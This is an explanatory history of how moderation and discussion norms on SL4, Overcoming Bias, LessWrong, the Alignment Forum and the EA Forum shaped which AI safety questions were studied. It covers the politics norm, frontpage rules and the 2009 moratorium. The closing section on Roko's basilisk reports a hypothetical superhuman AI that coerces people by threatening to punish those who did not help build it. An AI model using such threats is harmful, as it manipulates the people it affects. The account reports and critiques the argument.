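# How discussion norms in online research forums shaped which AI safety questions got studied

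## The forums and the questions at issue

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. From about 2000, much of the field's early thinking took place on a few sites founded and run by an overlapping group of people: the SL4 mailing list, the blog Overcoming Bias, the community site LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum). Each had its own rules and habits about what members should discuss. The best known is the politics norm, the expectation that members keep contested political subjects to a minimum. It owes much to "Politics is the Mind-Killer", a 2007 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Critics hold that such norms steered researchers away from asking who would control powerful AI systems, and for whose benefit. Some defenders reply that the norms made careful discussion possible, while others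 deny that anyone neglected those questions.

### Five forums and their owners

SL4 was an email list named after "Shock Level Four", Yudkowsky's grade for the ideas about future technology that most people find hardest to take in. Its first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* dates the list to "around 2001", but a dated first message is better evidence than a later recollection. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, one early member remembers SL4 as an offshoot of an older list, Extropians, for people who could talk coherently about the most extreme ideas. The biggest of these was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full breadth of human abilities. Members argued over whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default, and Yudkowsky argued that it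 would be dangerous.

In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its first stated purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so its founders meant to build such a system as well as study it. Yudkowsky was the central figure in both the institute and the SL4 list. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) told members that the list was a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and signed the message as the institute's research fellow.

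The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006 as a group blog on how people can bring their beliefs closer to reality. A few dozen people wrote for it, but most posts came from Hanson and Yudkowsky, according to the blog's *About* page. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was among the first contributors, and a notice from the same month, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), describes the blog as part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. The contributors brought their interest in AI to the blog. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky held a long debate there on whether a single AI system could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. MIRI later published the debate as an ebook.

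Early in 2009 Yudkowsky left for a new site, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became mainly Hanson's own blog. (Timelines gives the month as February, and a wiki entry on the EA Forum gives early March.) Yudkowsky filled LessWrong with his old posts about errors in human reasoning, grouped in series that readers came to call the Sequences. According to LessWrong's wiki, he had grown exasperated with the reasoning on SL4, left to do research, made less progress than he hoped, and then decided to teach people the thinking skills that AI safety research would need. The Singularity Institute (SIAI) valued the site for a similar reason, and its review of 2009 called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment". LessWrong's description of itself, as quoted in *Futurists blogging about thinking* (2011), listed both the institute and FHI as associated bodies. The people who gathered around the site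 and its aim of improving human reasoning are called the rationality community.

Activity peaked between 2011 and 2013, at more than 15,000 page views a day, then fell as Yudkowsky and other prominent writers turned to other things. In 2016–17, control of the site passed to a user named Vaniver, its "benevolent dictator for life" in the words of LessWrong's *Rationalist Movement*, who empowered Oliver Habryka to form a team. That team relaunched the site on new software in late 2017. Habryka and Ben Pace worked on it full time, with part-time support and oversight from MIRI, as they told readers on LessWrong; until then, volunteers had run the site. In 2021 the team became Lightcone Infrastructure. It was at first legally part of the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity that teaches reasoning skills and grew out of the same community. It later moved to its own nonprofit, according to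 Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, an appeal to donors.

The same team built the AI Alignment Forum. According to the EA Forum's wiki, a test version opened in July 2018 and the full site on 29 October, replacing the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, a guest post on MIRI's website, Habryka (2018) presented it as a hub for technical research and said that one core goal was to make it easier for new people to begin such research. Only members could post there directly. At launch there were 50 to 100 members, from MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, among others, according to the builders' launch FAQ on the forum. Each post also appeared on LessWrong, where everyone else could comment, and members could promote good work from LessWrong to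 the Alignment Forum. Shortly before its third birthday, the forum had about 2,000 posts from several hundred researchers, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!*.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good, and AI safety has drawn much of its staff and money from it. The movement's forum opened in 2014 with material from an earlier group blog, according to EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Forum*. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's main support organisation, later took it over. In a comment on *Changes to the EA Forum*, a former manager who signs as Ryan thanks the earlier moderators and welcomes "CEA's takeover". CEA's *About CEA* lists the forum's 2018 relaunch as a milestone, but not its 2014 opening.

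From 2018, two teams ran all the large forums still in use. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and CEA runs the EA Forum. Lightcone also wrote much of the EA Forum's code, so a feature designed for one site could easily appear on another. The two teams also shared donors. By the summer of 2022, Open Philanthropy had given $760,000 to LessWrong and Lightcone and more than $34.7 million to CEA. The Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had given them $2 million and nearly $14 million respectively. The figures for Lightcone come from the EA Forum, and those for CEA come from the forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism*.

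### Why the forums carried so much weight

Early AI safety researchers who disliked one venue's taste had few others to turn to, whereas a physicist can send a paper to another journal. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, as saying that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". FHI was a rare university base, and CHAI, founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, followed only in 2016. A dedicated journal came later still. The organisers of *An Alignment Journal* headed their announcement "Coming Soon", and their list of advisers dates from 2025 or later, because it includes someone from the UK AI Security Institute, which took that name in 2025.

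The Alignment Forum's builders wrote in their launch FAQ that they might have invested in a conference or a journal two decades earlier, but chose an online forum because it promised faster and more thorough peer review. *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, an earlier plea to revive LessWrong, makes a related argument. It says that ideas build on one another only if there is one place where a piece with enough votes will reliably be read and answered, and where somebody will object if an opponent later ignores it. Speed matters more now than it did then. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the research group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened at the frontier of AI to three years in other fields.

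The main reason to suspect that the forums shaped research is that the habits of a site everybody reads spread further than those of any single journal in a crowded field. But the forums' influence was never complete. FHI's scholars published books and papers, and writers who left LessWrong around 2013 set up blogs where, according to LessWrong's wiki, they could develop their own voice without asking whether a piece fell within the site's bounds. This gives a little support to both sides, since writers felt those bounds but could publish elsewhere.

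### Technical alignment, governance and power

Technical alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. A typical question is how to train a system so that it still does what they intended in situations its training didn't cover.

AI governance is the study and practice of laws, institutions, agreements and company rules that control how people build and use AI. Someone working in the field might ask whether a state should require a licence for training the largest models, and how inspectors would catch a firm that trained one in secret.

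Questions of power concern who controls AI systems, whose values those systems serve, and how AI shifts power between people, firms and states. One example is who could overrule a company's directors if the company gained a long lead over all its rivals.

These categories overlap. A licensing law is a matter of governance, but it also moves power from firms to the state, or perhaps from small firms to large ones that can afford to comply. A researcher can also turn a question of power into a technical one. Yudkowsky did this in 2004 with "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", which proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. The proposal answers the question of whose values count with a design specification that gives no role to courts or voters. Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson was also partly about whether one AI project or many would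 dominate.

So the charge that the forums ignored power altogether is too strong. A careful critic must make a narrower claim, such as that members seldom treated power as a contest between existing groups, or gave little thought to the institutions that might restrain whoever won. Estimates of the governance field's size also depend on where one draws these lines.

### How a forum can steer research

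The bluntest way for a forum to influence which questions get studied is to forbid a subject. A moderator deletes a post or declares a topic closed, as LessWrong's organisers did for a time in 2009 with AI. A ban also prevents posts from being written, because writers who know the rule don't start them. Bans do, however, tend to leave a record.

A site can also leave a post up and show it to fewer people. LessWrong's moderators separate Frontpage posts, which can appear on the default homepage, from Personal blogposts, which stay on the site but off that page. Karma, the score a post, comment or user gets from other users' votes, affects visibility without any moderator's decision. An author can keep writing about an unwelcome subject, but getting few replies eventually becomes a reason to write about something else.

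Rewarding other subjects has much the same effect as disapproving of one. Moderators or voters can reward posts by curating them, which means selecting them for extra prominence. Forums can also offer money. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Additional plans for the new EA Forum* announced plans for monthly prizes of $1,000, $500 and $200 on the relaunched forum, with the moderators and three leading users as judges. A prize for the best post does not explicitly favour any subject, so it steers research only if the judges prefer some subjects to others.

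Before the Alignment Forum launched, its builders asked invitees how often they wanted to see each of eight kinds of post, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything they saw). The 34 who answered gave new theoretical alignment research an average of 4.4, new machine-learning alignment research 4.2, and general forecasting about AGI 2.2. The eight kinds did not include governance, which is unsurprising for a site about technical alignment. The respondents were a small, hand-picked group, but newcomers could see from the published results which kinds of post would get that group's attention.

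Before any of this, a forum attracts some people and repels others, which determines who is there to vote. In March 1999, before SL4, Yudkowsky had opened a restricted list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about smarter-than-human intelligence as fast as possible. Its charter, in *LIST*, limited discussion to specific efforts and immediate choices, and one reason it gave for restricting entry was to keep posts intelligent and practical. SL4 preferred advanced topics to the basics, and its organisers described the chat room on its website as "sometimes newbie-friendly", unlike the mailing list. In *My Recollection*, an early member recalls it becoming clear that "we were all too stupid to help" with Friendly AI. A forum that gathers programmers and probability theory enthusiasts will mostly produce the questions they enjoy, even if no rule excludes others. This effect is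 the hardest to find evidence for, because a political scientist who read LessWrong for an afternoon in 2010 and never came back would not appear in any moderation log or vote tally.

### What a claim of neglect has to establish

A forum may discourage political discussion, and its members may write little about power, without the first causing the second. Anyone who blames the norm first needs to state a standard for judging whether researchers studied the subject too little, since a small number of posts could mean either that they neglected it or that it deserved few. The standard might be the subject's importance relative to others, the share of people and money that similar work gets in comparable fields such as nuclear security, or what researchers later said they should have been doing. A critic and a defender of the norm who use different standards can agree on the number of posts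 and still disagree about whether researchers neglected the subject.

The norm also cannot have made questions of power scarce unless it came first. Members of SL4 were arguing about how to make a superhuman AI friendly, and about who was clever enough to help, years before Yudkowsky's essay on politics. If questions of power were already scarce on SL4, the essay cannot have been the original cause. It could still have kept them scarce when the field was growing and newcomers might have brought other interests.

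The norm must also apply to the missing subject. A norm against arguing about parties and elections does not obviously cover a treaty on AI training or the structure of a company's board. Members or moderators may have applied it that broadly, or writers may only have feared that they would. Each possibility would leave different evidence, and the wording of the rule alone cannot show which happened.

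The hardest part is accounting for rival causes, which are common in the forums' history. The founders of the Singularity Institute set out in 2000 to build an AI, and in April 2013 MIRI announced that it would do less public outreach and shift its research to mathematics. Both decisions can be explained without a discussion norm. Other possible causes include members' training, the preferences of shared donors, and a belief that AI would arrive too suddenly for law to matter. A norm and a gap in research may also have a common cause. A founder who thinks politics wastes good minds will write essays against it and choose other problems to work on, so the norm and the gap appear together though neither produced the other. Comparing the same writers on sites with different rules, or one site before and after a rule changed, can help separate these causes. Even when there is a rival cause, the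 norm may account for part of a gap, and researchers can then estimate how much smaller the gap would have been without the norm.

Suppose a count showed almost no governance work on the Alignment Forum. A defender could attribute this to a division of labour, since the forum was built for technical work and governance researchers could post on the EA Forum. A critic could answer that giving the field's best-connected researchers a separate place for technical work alone was itself a way of steering them. Both would agree about what happened in 2018, but to settle their disagreement they would need to know what those 50 to 100 people would otherwise have read and written.

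## What the written rules said about politics

The politics norm takes its name and much of its authority from *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, a short essay by Yudkowsky about how writers should choose their examples. He published it on 18 February 2007, according to *SEQ RERUN: Politics is the Mind-Killer*, a later repost on LessWrong. He wrote it for readers of Overcoming Bias, two years before LessWrong opened. The essay contains no rule that a moderator could enforce.

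### The 2007 essay

Yudkowsky begins by arguing that politics decided which early humans survived, had allies and found mates. Someone who argues about the minimum wage today, he says, is acting on instincts that evolved when backing the wrong side could be fatal. He calls the evolutionary reasons obvious and cites no research for them.

He then describes how those instincts lead people who have picked a side to treat arguments as soldiers. They support every argument for their own side and attack every argument for the other, because conceding a point feels like betraying a comrade. Scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work can lose the habit as soon as a question has a "Blue" and a "Green" position, his names for two rival camps.

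Yudkowsky advises writers making a point about science or reasoning to avoid contemporary politics where possible. If the point is itself political, he recommends using Louis XVI and the French Revolution. His example of what to avoid is a standard AI problem that illustrates nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Given that all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, students must decide whether Nixon is a pacifist. Yudkowsky objects that the choice of Nixon distracts students from the logic and may make Republicans feel unwelcome in the field. This is the essay's only mention of AI.

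Yudkowsky adds that he is not asking anyone to be apolitical, or even as neutral as Wikipedia tries to be. He says writers can discuss an attempt to ban evolution from schools if that is their subject, but shouldn't blame the whole Republican Party for it. This goes further than advice about examples, because he says it doesn't matter whether the party really is at fault. A writer who follows him may therefore leave out a true statement about who is responsible. That omission matters little in an essay on probability, but a good deal in one about who is gaining control of a technology.

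One sentence in the essay can also be read more broadly. Yudkowsky writes that politics is a terrible domain for learning or discussing rationality "unless all the discussants are already rational", a condition no public forum can meet. He was talking about discussions of rationality, but on a site devoted to rationality nearly every discussion could count as one. The wiki summary in the repost begins its advice with "If you must talk about politics", which sounds more grudging than the original, although it limits the advice to teaching. In *Mod Notice about Election Discussion* (2020), LessWrong's moderators acknowledged that the essay had turned into a norm "a bit more expansive than the original post suggests". Critics who blame the essay for everything people later did in its name are therefore partly blaming it for a norm that went further than the essay did.

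### LessWrong's 2017 guidelines

When the relaunched LessWrong entered open beta in September 2017, the team published guidelines for frontpage posts and comments. The team banned things such as threats, harassment and spam, but only asked users to keep "hot-button political issues" to a minimum. It made the same request about discussion of the community itself, subjects the public already discusses widely, and matters of passing interest, such as what a politician has been doing.

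The team gave several reasons for limiting political posts. Political issues spread virally and can dominate a site. They often do poorly on tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and neglectedness (how few people are already working on the problem), two tests that effective altruists use to choose causes. Strong feelings make it harder for people to reach agreement or practise their reasoning, and much of the discussion follows news that nobody will care about in a few years. The team also quoted Yudkowsky's line that politics is a terrible domain in which to learn rationality, which he had written as advice on how to teach.

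Few of these reasons applied to AI governance in 2017. Hardly anyone worked on it, no large party had built a campaign around it, and the question of who would control advanced AI would stay relevant for more than a few weeks. The same guidelines described the best topics as usually "consequential and neglected ones", which fits AI governance well. An author who took the stated reasons seriously could have concluded that more work on the subject would be welcome on the frontpage.

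The team admitted that it isn't always clear what counts as a hot-button issue, and asked users to use their judgement rather than agonise or argue about it. This avoided quarrels over definitions, but an author with a borderline draft couldn't be sure whether the rule covered it, and a cautious author might well choose another subject.

One user asked whether the switch from politics in general to hot-button issues was deliberate. Another thought it put the line in the right place, accepting economics and voting methods but excluding race, gender and Donald Trump unless the post was exceptional. A team member agreed and added that he didn't expect political discussion to increase. The official reading was therefore narrow at first. But moderators also considered whether the comments on a post were likely to stay within the guidelines, so a calm post on a sensitive subject could lose its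 place because of how readers might respond.

### What the frontpage split hides

LessWrong's rules handle politics mostly by separating Frontpage posts from Personal blogposts. Every new post starts as a Personal blogpost, and a moderator decides whether to move it to the Frontpage. *LessWrong FAQ* (2019), written by team member Ruby, lists three conditions for Frontpage posts: they must be broadly relevant to the site's main interests, be "timeless" (not about recent events), and try to explain rather than persuade. Personal blogposts can be about anything, including divisive topics, which the moderators generally keep off the Frontpage.

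Readers can still find a Personal blogpost by ticking a box on the homepage, or through the page of all posts, the author's profile or the feed of recent comments. But moderators sometimes remove controversial or political discussions from the comment feed, partly so that newcomers don't see them first, and the 2020 notice warned that posts about the presidential election might also disappear from the page of all posts. Moderators curate only frontpage posts. By January 2025, curated posts went by email to more than 30,000 subscribers, over half of whom typically opened the message.

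So a regular reader with the right settings might hardly notice the difference, while a first-time visitor would see a site without politics. The moderators intended this. In *1/9/2018 Update* (2018) they described personal blogs as a space for ideas that shouldn't be "front-and-center for new users", such as politics, community matters and calls to action. *Renaming "Frontpage"*, a later proposal to find a better label, gives the related reason that the first posts people see teach them what the community cares about. Its author worried that keeping a post off the frontpage seemed too harsh a judgment of it, and liked "Whiteboard" as a replacement name.

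Moderators have insisted that the split has nothing to do with quality. In *Brief comment on frontpage/personal distinction*, one of them compares the frontpage to the journals where physicists publish their best work, which would be worse if they also carried internal disputes and politics. The same moderator had moved a post about the community to its author's blog, and suggested publishing the general model on the frontpage and applying it to the community in a separate personal post. Someone writing about power could likewise use the frontpage for a general account of why AI developers race and a personal blog for the part about particular companies, but many more readers would then see the theory than the cases that might test it.

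The requirement to explain rather than persuade may matter more for AI governance than the rule about politics does. A researcher can report a result in technical alignment without asking anybody to do anything, but a policy proposal nearly always recommends something, and the better the case for it, the more it looks like persuasion. The requirement can therefore favour technical work even when nobody dislikes politics.

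The moderators disagreed about whether frontpage decisions should depend on a post's political content or its lasting interest. One of them reversed a colleague's decision to put a political post on the frontpage, then told users that the team was divided. Habryka and another colleague leaned towards allowing political posts if they were timeless. The moderator reported Habryka's view that he had always intended this and that the wording about politics came from a "game-of-telephone" within the team. The moderator who made the ruling was in the minority, and thought "avoid politics" was too important in practice to give up. An author hoping for the frontpage would need to explain why the question will still matter in ten years to satisfy Habryka, but would need to draw readers' attention away from the conflict to satisfy the other moderator.

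### The EA Forum's election policy

The EA Forum's moderators wrote their policy on politics during a US presidential campaign. They accepted that politics matters for improving the world, but said that partisan discussion polarises public forums, takes up a community's attention and leads to emotional arguments. They listed the kinds of post that would stay in the forum's Personal Blog category, off the homepage, and the kinds that could appear on the homepage, but banned nothing for being political. Lizka's *Guide to norms on the Forum* repeats both lists.

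Posts for or against a candidate go to the Personal Blog category. Posts that neutrally ask for opinions on a candidate go there too, because the moderators expected the answers to be advocacy. So do posts on policies with only a tenuous link to the main EA causes, such as a politician's view of gun rights. Posts can still appear on the homepage if they discuss general methods for scoring any candidate or policy questions that bear directly on a core EA cause. For the latter, the moderators gave the example of a campaign to increase Canada's development aid. They also reserved the right to make exceptions, for instance if a party dedicated to destroying human civilisation led the polls in a nuclear-armed state.

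This policy is easier to apply than LessWrong's guidelines because it depends on what a post is for and which cause it serves. It also favors causes the movement already cares about. One user pointed out that there was no official list of main causes and that the policy might help sideline an important area that effective altruists had so far overlooked, and proposed a trial period with political posts on the homepage. This objection has less force for AI safety, which has long been one of the movement's main causes, but more force for work on how companies or states gain power, unless the author shows how that work bears on AI risk.

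### Three posts under each text

Three hypothetical posts illustrate the distinctions in the rules. One proposes an international treaty to limit training of the largest AI models. Another analyses which state would end up controlling advanced AI. The third endorses a presidential candidate for their position on AI.

| Post | The 2007 essay | LessWrong's frontpage rules | The EA Forum's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
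| AI treaty | Acceptable, because politics is the subject and not just an example | Frontpage if it explains how a treaty would work; Personal blogpost if it campaigns for one or follows the news | Frontpage |
| Which state would control AI | Acceptable, if the author avoids digs at one side | Frontpage if it deals with lasting causes; doubtful if it turns on current leaders | Frontpage if the link to AI risk is clear |
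| Endorsement of a candidate | Acceptable as a subject, but hard to write without taking a side | Personal blogpost | Personal Blog, whatever the reasons for the endorsement |

The treaty proposal fits the written rules most easily. Nothing in the essay counts against it, and the EA Forum's policy nearly invites it. On LessWrong, whether it is acceptable depends on its tone and timing. An account of how inspectors might verify a limit on training would meet LessWrong's conditions, but an appeal by the same author to sign a treaty before next month's summit would fail two of them.

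The analysis of state control is the hard case, and it comes closest to what critics say is missing. It should do well on a test of lasting interest, since the question will matter for as long as states compete over AI. But a moderator who applied the test of politics might expect a post about the United States and China to start a fight in the comments. The two camps on LessWrong's team could therefore have reached opposite decisions about the same post. One member had found the norm itself odd, because members discussed ethics and AI systems that might take over the world, yet expected never to arrive at a political controversy. This member argued that even Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition would need some way to vote on human values or weigh them against each other.

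The endorsement does not meet the written rules on either site, and the EA Forum has had a real case. In November 2024, Rendall complained in *Politics and the EA Forum* that moderators had removed an endorsement from the homepage even though it was based on AI governance and four other concerns of effective altruists. The removal followed the written policy exactly.

Neither site's rules would have stopped a careful writer from publishing on AI governance, or even on control of AI by states. The rules demoted advocacy, news and partisan quarrels. If they also discouraged work on questions of power, they did so in borderline cases, where an author couldn't predict whether a post would be demoted or could hardly discuss the subject without making a recommendation.

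### The defenders' case

LessWrong's moderators feared above all that outside political fights would take over the site. In their 2020 notice, they repeated the writer Ben Landau-Taylor's comparison of election seasons to swarms of locusts, which a community can keep out until they move on. They also described how a takeover might happen. A forum begins with people who care only about rationality. Then others join who care mostly about rationality and a little about politics, and they talk politics with each other. Their conversations attract people who care even more about politics, while members who find politics dull or fear for their reputations gradually leave.

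The mechanism is plausible, but the moderators gave no example of it on LessWrong. One user searched for past swarms and found little, and another could remember only isolated individuals. A team member replied that there had been "basically just a ban" during the previous election, though someone else recalled only a voluntary custom. The team member worried that political writing on the new personal blogs, where the ban no longer applied, would change the culture of the whole site.

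Much the same exchange took place under Rendall's complaint. James Herbert, a forum user, asked for examples of political discussions that had harmed the EA Forum. Another user answered that they had mostly been civil, and credited the forum's policies and culture. A few people mentioned heated threads about a conference that had hosted controversial speakers, which Herbert thought were a different sort of thing. The absence of political fights could mean either that the rule worked or that nobody needed it. Herbert suggested relaxing the rule for a while, since moderators could always tighten it again. That would produce better evidence than either side had, but it might be harder to reverse than he thought. If the LessWrong moderators were right about who joins and who leaves, a change in membership could outlast the experiment.

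Reputation was another concern. One user commenting on the 2020 notice feared that outsiders would associate LessWrong with politically incorrect ideas merely because members argued about them in good faith, and that some members would leave to avoid the association. Yet this user wanted the moderators to make political discussion safer instead of discouraging it, and regretted not having learned more about politics earlier. A reputation for partisanship was a greater risk for AI safety than for most hobbies discussed on forums, because it could affect how officials received researchers.

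Several people who replied to Rendall made that point about effective altruism as a whole. One argued that the movement has to work with whoever wins, and that nearly all its partisan posts about the United States would favour the same side. He also noted that US law limits partisan activity by charities such as the one behind the forum. Another saw a choice between keeping issues such as AI non-partisan and rallying one political faction around them. Someone who wants both parties to vote for an AI law has good reason to keep endorsements off the homepage, so this defence of the norm is compatible with much governance work. It is harder to reconcile with questions about power, because an author who asks which government would abuse advanced AI, or which party is too close to the companies, may need to say something that one side will resent.

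Habryka defended the EA Forum's decision by saying that few topics are as hard to discuss rationally as US partisan politics. He wrote that the forum "disincentivized" the subject but didn't ban it. The AI researcher Neel Nanda added that discussing it well was difficult but not impossible, and thought conversations on political posts would be better if only readers who had chosen to see them took part. A user called lilly objected that this was a double standard, because the forum had shown long and bitter threads on its homepage about a dispute involving Nonlinear, an EA organisation, and that dispute mattered far less than a presidential election. Nanda agreed that this was inconsistent, but would have made those threads less visible too.

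A member of the old LessWrong who wrote about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, made a different argument, about what people should work on. The member cited the mathematician Richard Hamming, who had explained that physicists at Bell Labs ignored antigravity, despite the prizes it would bring, because they had no "attack", meaning no promising way to begin. The member argued that decision theory had an attack, thanks mostly to Yudkowsky and one other contributor, but that politics didn't. LessWrong's political discussions had stayed polite but made no progress, so in the member's view anyone without a specific breakthrough would do better to talk about maths. The member later clarified that this wasn't a demand for silence, and that political posts would be welcome once somebody had found an attack.

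This defence bears most directly on the choice of research questions, because it ranks maths above politics as a use of members' time. Another member disagreed. He argued that earlier generations had already found the easy results in maths and an open forum full of amateurs was badly placed to find more, while the softer subjects were in such disorder that careful amateurs might improve on them. He added that people who give up thinking about politics can be pushed around by forces they don't understand. The reply was that amateurs would mostly produce plausible but wrong contrarian ideas, which other members lacked the expertise to refute. Someone else disliked the idea of solving politics "conclusively", since people want different things and politics is partly how they argue about it.

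Both sides had a point about LessWrong at the time, but a foothold is partly the result of earlier effort. Decision theory had one on the site because a few gifted people had spent years on it. Nobody had made a comparable effort on how institutions might restrain the owners of a powerful AI. If a community waits for a breakthrough before discussing a subject, fewer people will be looking for one. One participant in the discussion suggested a more practical course of breaking political questions into pieces small enough to settle.

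### The rules today

LessWrong still separates the two kinds of post, and its rules for politics have become more explicit. In *LessWrong Political Prerequisites*, Raemon (2021), one of the site's moderators, asks members to read a set of essays before discussing politics and to be especially careful and charitable when they do. News-driven posts, including much of mainstream politics, don't reach the frontpage. Raemon advises new users who came for a political argument to start with other subjects.

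According to Habryka, LessWrong stopped discouraging posts about US politics around 2021, as politics became relevant to more of its members' goals, but such posts still need to be timeless and non-partisan to reach the frontpage. Raemon tested these limits in January 2026 with *What's a good methodology for "is Trump unusual about executive overreach…"*, which asked how to measure whether the president's conduct was unprecedented. One reader protested that LessWrong was "marvelously politics-free" and should stay so, but decided after some replies that this had been an overreaction. Raemon answered critics that Yudkowsky had only warned against unnecessary political examples, and that members had discussed covid, Ukraine and the risk of nuclear war when these seemed important. Raemon also argued that keeping politics off the site led people to discuss it in private, where they met less disagreement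 and reached conclusions that then surprised everyone else.

The requirement that posts be of lasting interest now causes more difficulty for posts about AI than the wording about politics does. Laws, lawsuits and company decisions about AI arrive as news, and a member of LessWrong's team has conceded that the two categories are working less well as the amount of such news grows. The team has also begun to move political "quick takes", short informal posts that used to reach the frontpage by default, to where most visitors won't see them. During a discussion of that change, a user who had read the site since 2012 admitted that they still didn't know what standards a full post had to meet.

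The EA Forum has kept its election policy. Under Lizka's guide, which lists the moderators as of August 2025, endorsements still go in the Personal Blog category, and policy posts on core causes can still appear on the homepage. The guide also suggests avoiding controversial examples that aren't central to the point, nearly the same request Yudkowsky made in 2007.

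## What moderators forbade, removed or moved out of sight

Moderators were enforcing something close to the politics norm nearly five years before Yudkowsky published the essay that named it. The earliest ruling dates from 2002 and probably comes from SL4.

### A ruling from 2002

SL4 grew out of the Extropians list, whose members often complained about their own political arguments. In October 2001 one of them proposed a week without politics or wisecracks. English (2001), in *Re: META: List Focus*, begged him to keep the wisecracks but promised to stay out of politics unless there was "a clear extropian point to be made". But by April 2002 another member thought that politics and propaganda had become most participants' main purpose. Du Pasquier (2002) quoted that complaint in *META: take off-topic discussions to Exi BBS* and wanted to send current politics to a separate bulletin board.

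Two days later, in *Re: POLITICS + POSTHUMAN FUTURES*, Yudkowsky (2002) cited a stricter list as a model. When a political discussion seemed about to start on that list, a moderator told members that political issues without "direct" futuristic content didn't belong there. Yudkowsky replaced the list's name with asterisks, though he admitted this fooled no one. The list was very likely SL4, because the moderator contrasted it with Extropians and spoke of what a Singularitarian should do, but the message doesn't confirm this.

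The moderator's reasons were similar to those in the later 2007 essay. The moderator argued that genes inherited from hunter-gatherers make people pay too much attention to factions, and that politics seen from the inside is "a sport with teams". Members could have a favourite team, and it might even be the best one, but they shouldn't cheer for it on the list. The moderator also argued that people with better ways to affect the future were misdirecting their effort by spending it on political argument. The 2007 essay doesn't express this view about what people should work on. The moderator offered it "in personal capacity" and kept it apart from the ruling, though members may have found the two harder to separate.

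The ruling itself left room for questions of power, because who would control a superhuman AI is about as directly futuristic as a political question can be. If the list was SL4, a norm restricting political discussion was in force before the Singularity Institute was two years old, so defenders can't rule out the norm as a cause merely by showing that the 2007 essay came too late. Critics would still need to show that members had wanted to discuss control of AI and held back.

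### The 2009 moratorium

When LessWrong opened, it asked members on its "About" page not to mention the singularity (the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence) or artificial general intelligence until the end of April 2009. The stated purpose was to prevent "topic drift" while the community was being established. One user took the request as a reaction to the months Yudkowsky had just spent writing about AI on Overcoming Bias. Members soon called the subjects "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and the Singularity Institute "The Institute that Must Not be Named", according to the LessWrong wiki's *Topic that must not be named*.

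Users enforced the request themselves. In a thread that invited people to confess unusual beliefs, a user called Daniel listed several about AI. He thought AI had to become an empirical science, and that computer science, with its emphasis on logic and formal proof, was nearly the worst background for approaching it. Another user thanked him and said the thread should go no further, because such topics had to wait until May. Somebody else asked whether the ban, which named two subjects, also covered puzzles about Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices.

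The same users discussed what should happen after April. One proposed a sister site for AI on the same software. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute thought this was worth considering because it would let LessWrong remain a separate community for rationality. Another user suggested flags that would let readers hide topics many of them didn't want to see, and listed both Friendly AI and libertarian politics as candidates. The Alignment Forum, which opened nine years later, was much like the proposed sister site.

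The moratorium lasted about two months and had a published end date, so it probably delayed some posts and prevented few. Yudkowsky barred all discussion of AI, including his own main subject, so the founders were not simply protecting technical work from political work. Still, Daniel's list questioned which kind of scientist should be working on AI, a question a young field would do well to hear early, and another member asked him to stop.

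### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko published an argument against Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the goal that Yudkowsky had proposed for a superhuman AI. Roko assumed that a benevolent AI would want people to build it as soon as possible. It couldn't change the past, but people alive today might predict that it would punish them and be frightened into helping. The AI might therefore commit itself to punishing anyone who had known about threats to humanity's survival and hadn't given all their disposable income to reducing them. Such a threat could only work on people who had thought about it, so reading the argument was supposed to put the reader in danger. The argument became known as "Roko's basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

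Most commenters rejected the argument, objecting that the AI, once it existed, would gain nothing by spending resources on punishing people for old decisions. Yudkowsky also thought that a sensible agent should ignore such blackmail, but he still called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the subject. He said at the time that he didn't want to give a future AI any motive to carry out the threat. He also said he wanted to spare readers nightmares, which, according to Roko, one person at the Singularity Institute was already having.

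Four years later, on Reddit, Yudkowsky called his outburst foolish. He said he had never believed Roko's version, but had deleted the post because he feared that somebody might find a variant that worked. He thought no variant could benefit anyone, so he saw no reason to leave the post up. He was treating it as a potential information hazard, meaning true information whose spread may cause harm.

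One user defended the deletion by saying that Roko's argument didn't deserve protection if it was false, and that no informed person would want to read it if it was true. This overlooks readers who wanted to know whether the institute's proposed goal for an AI was a good one. Roko concluded that designers should replace that goal with one that couldn't lead an AI to threaten the people trying to reduce the risk. Yudkowsky had removed both a technical argument about decision theory and a criticism of how a very powerful AI built to his specification might treat people who failed to help it.

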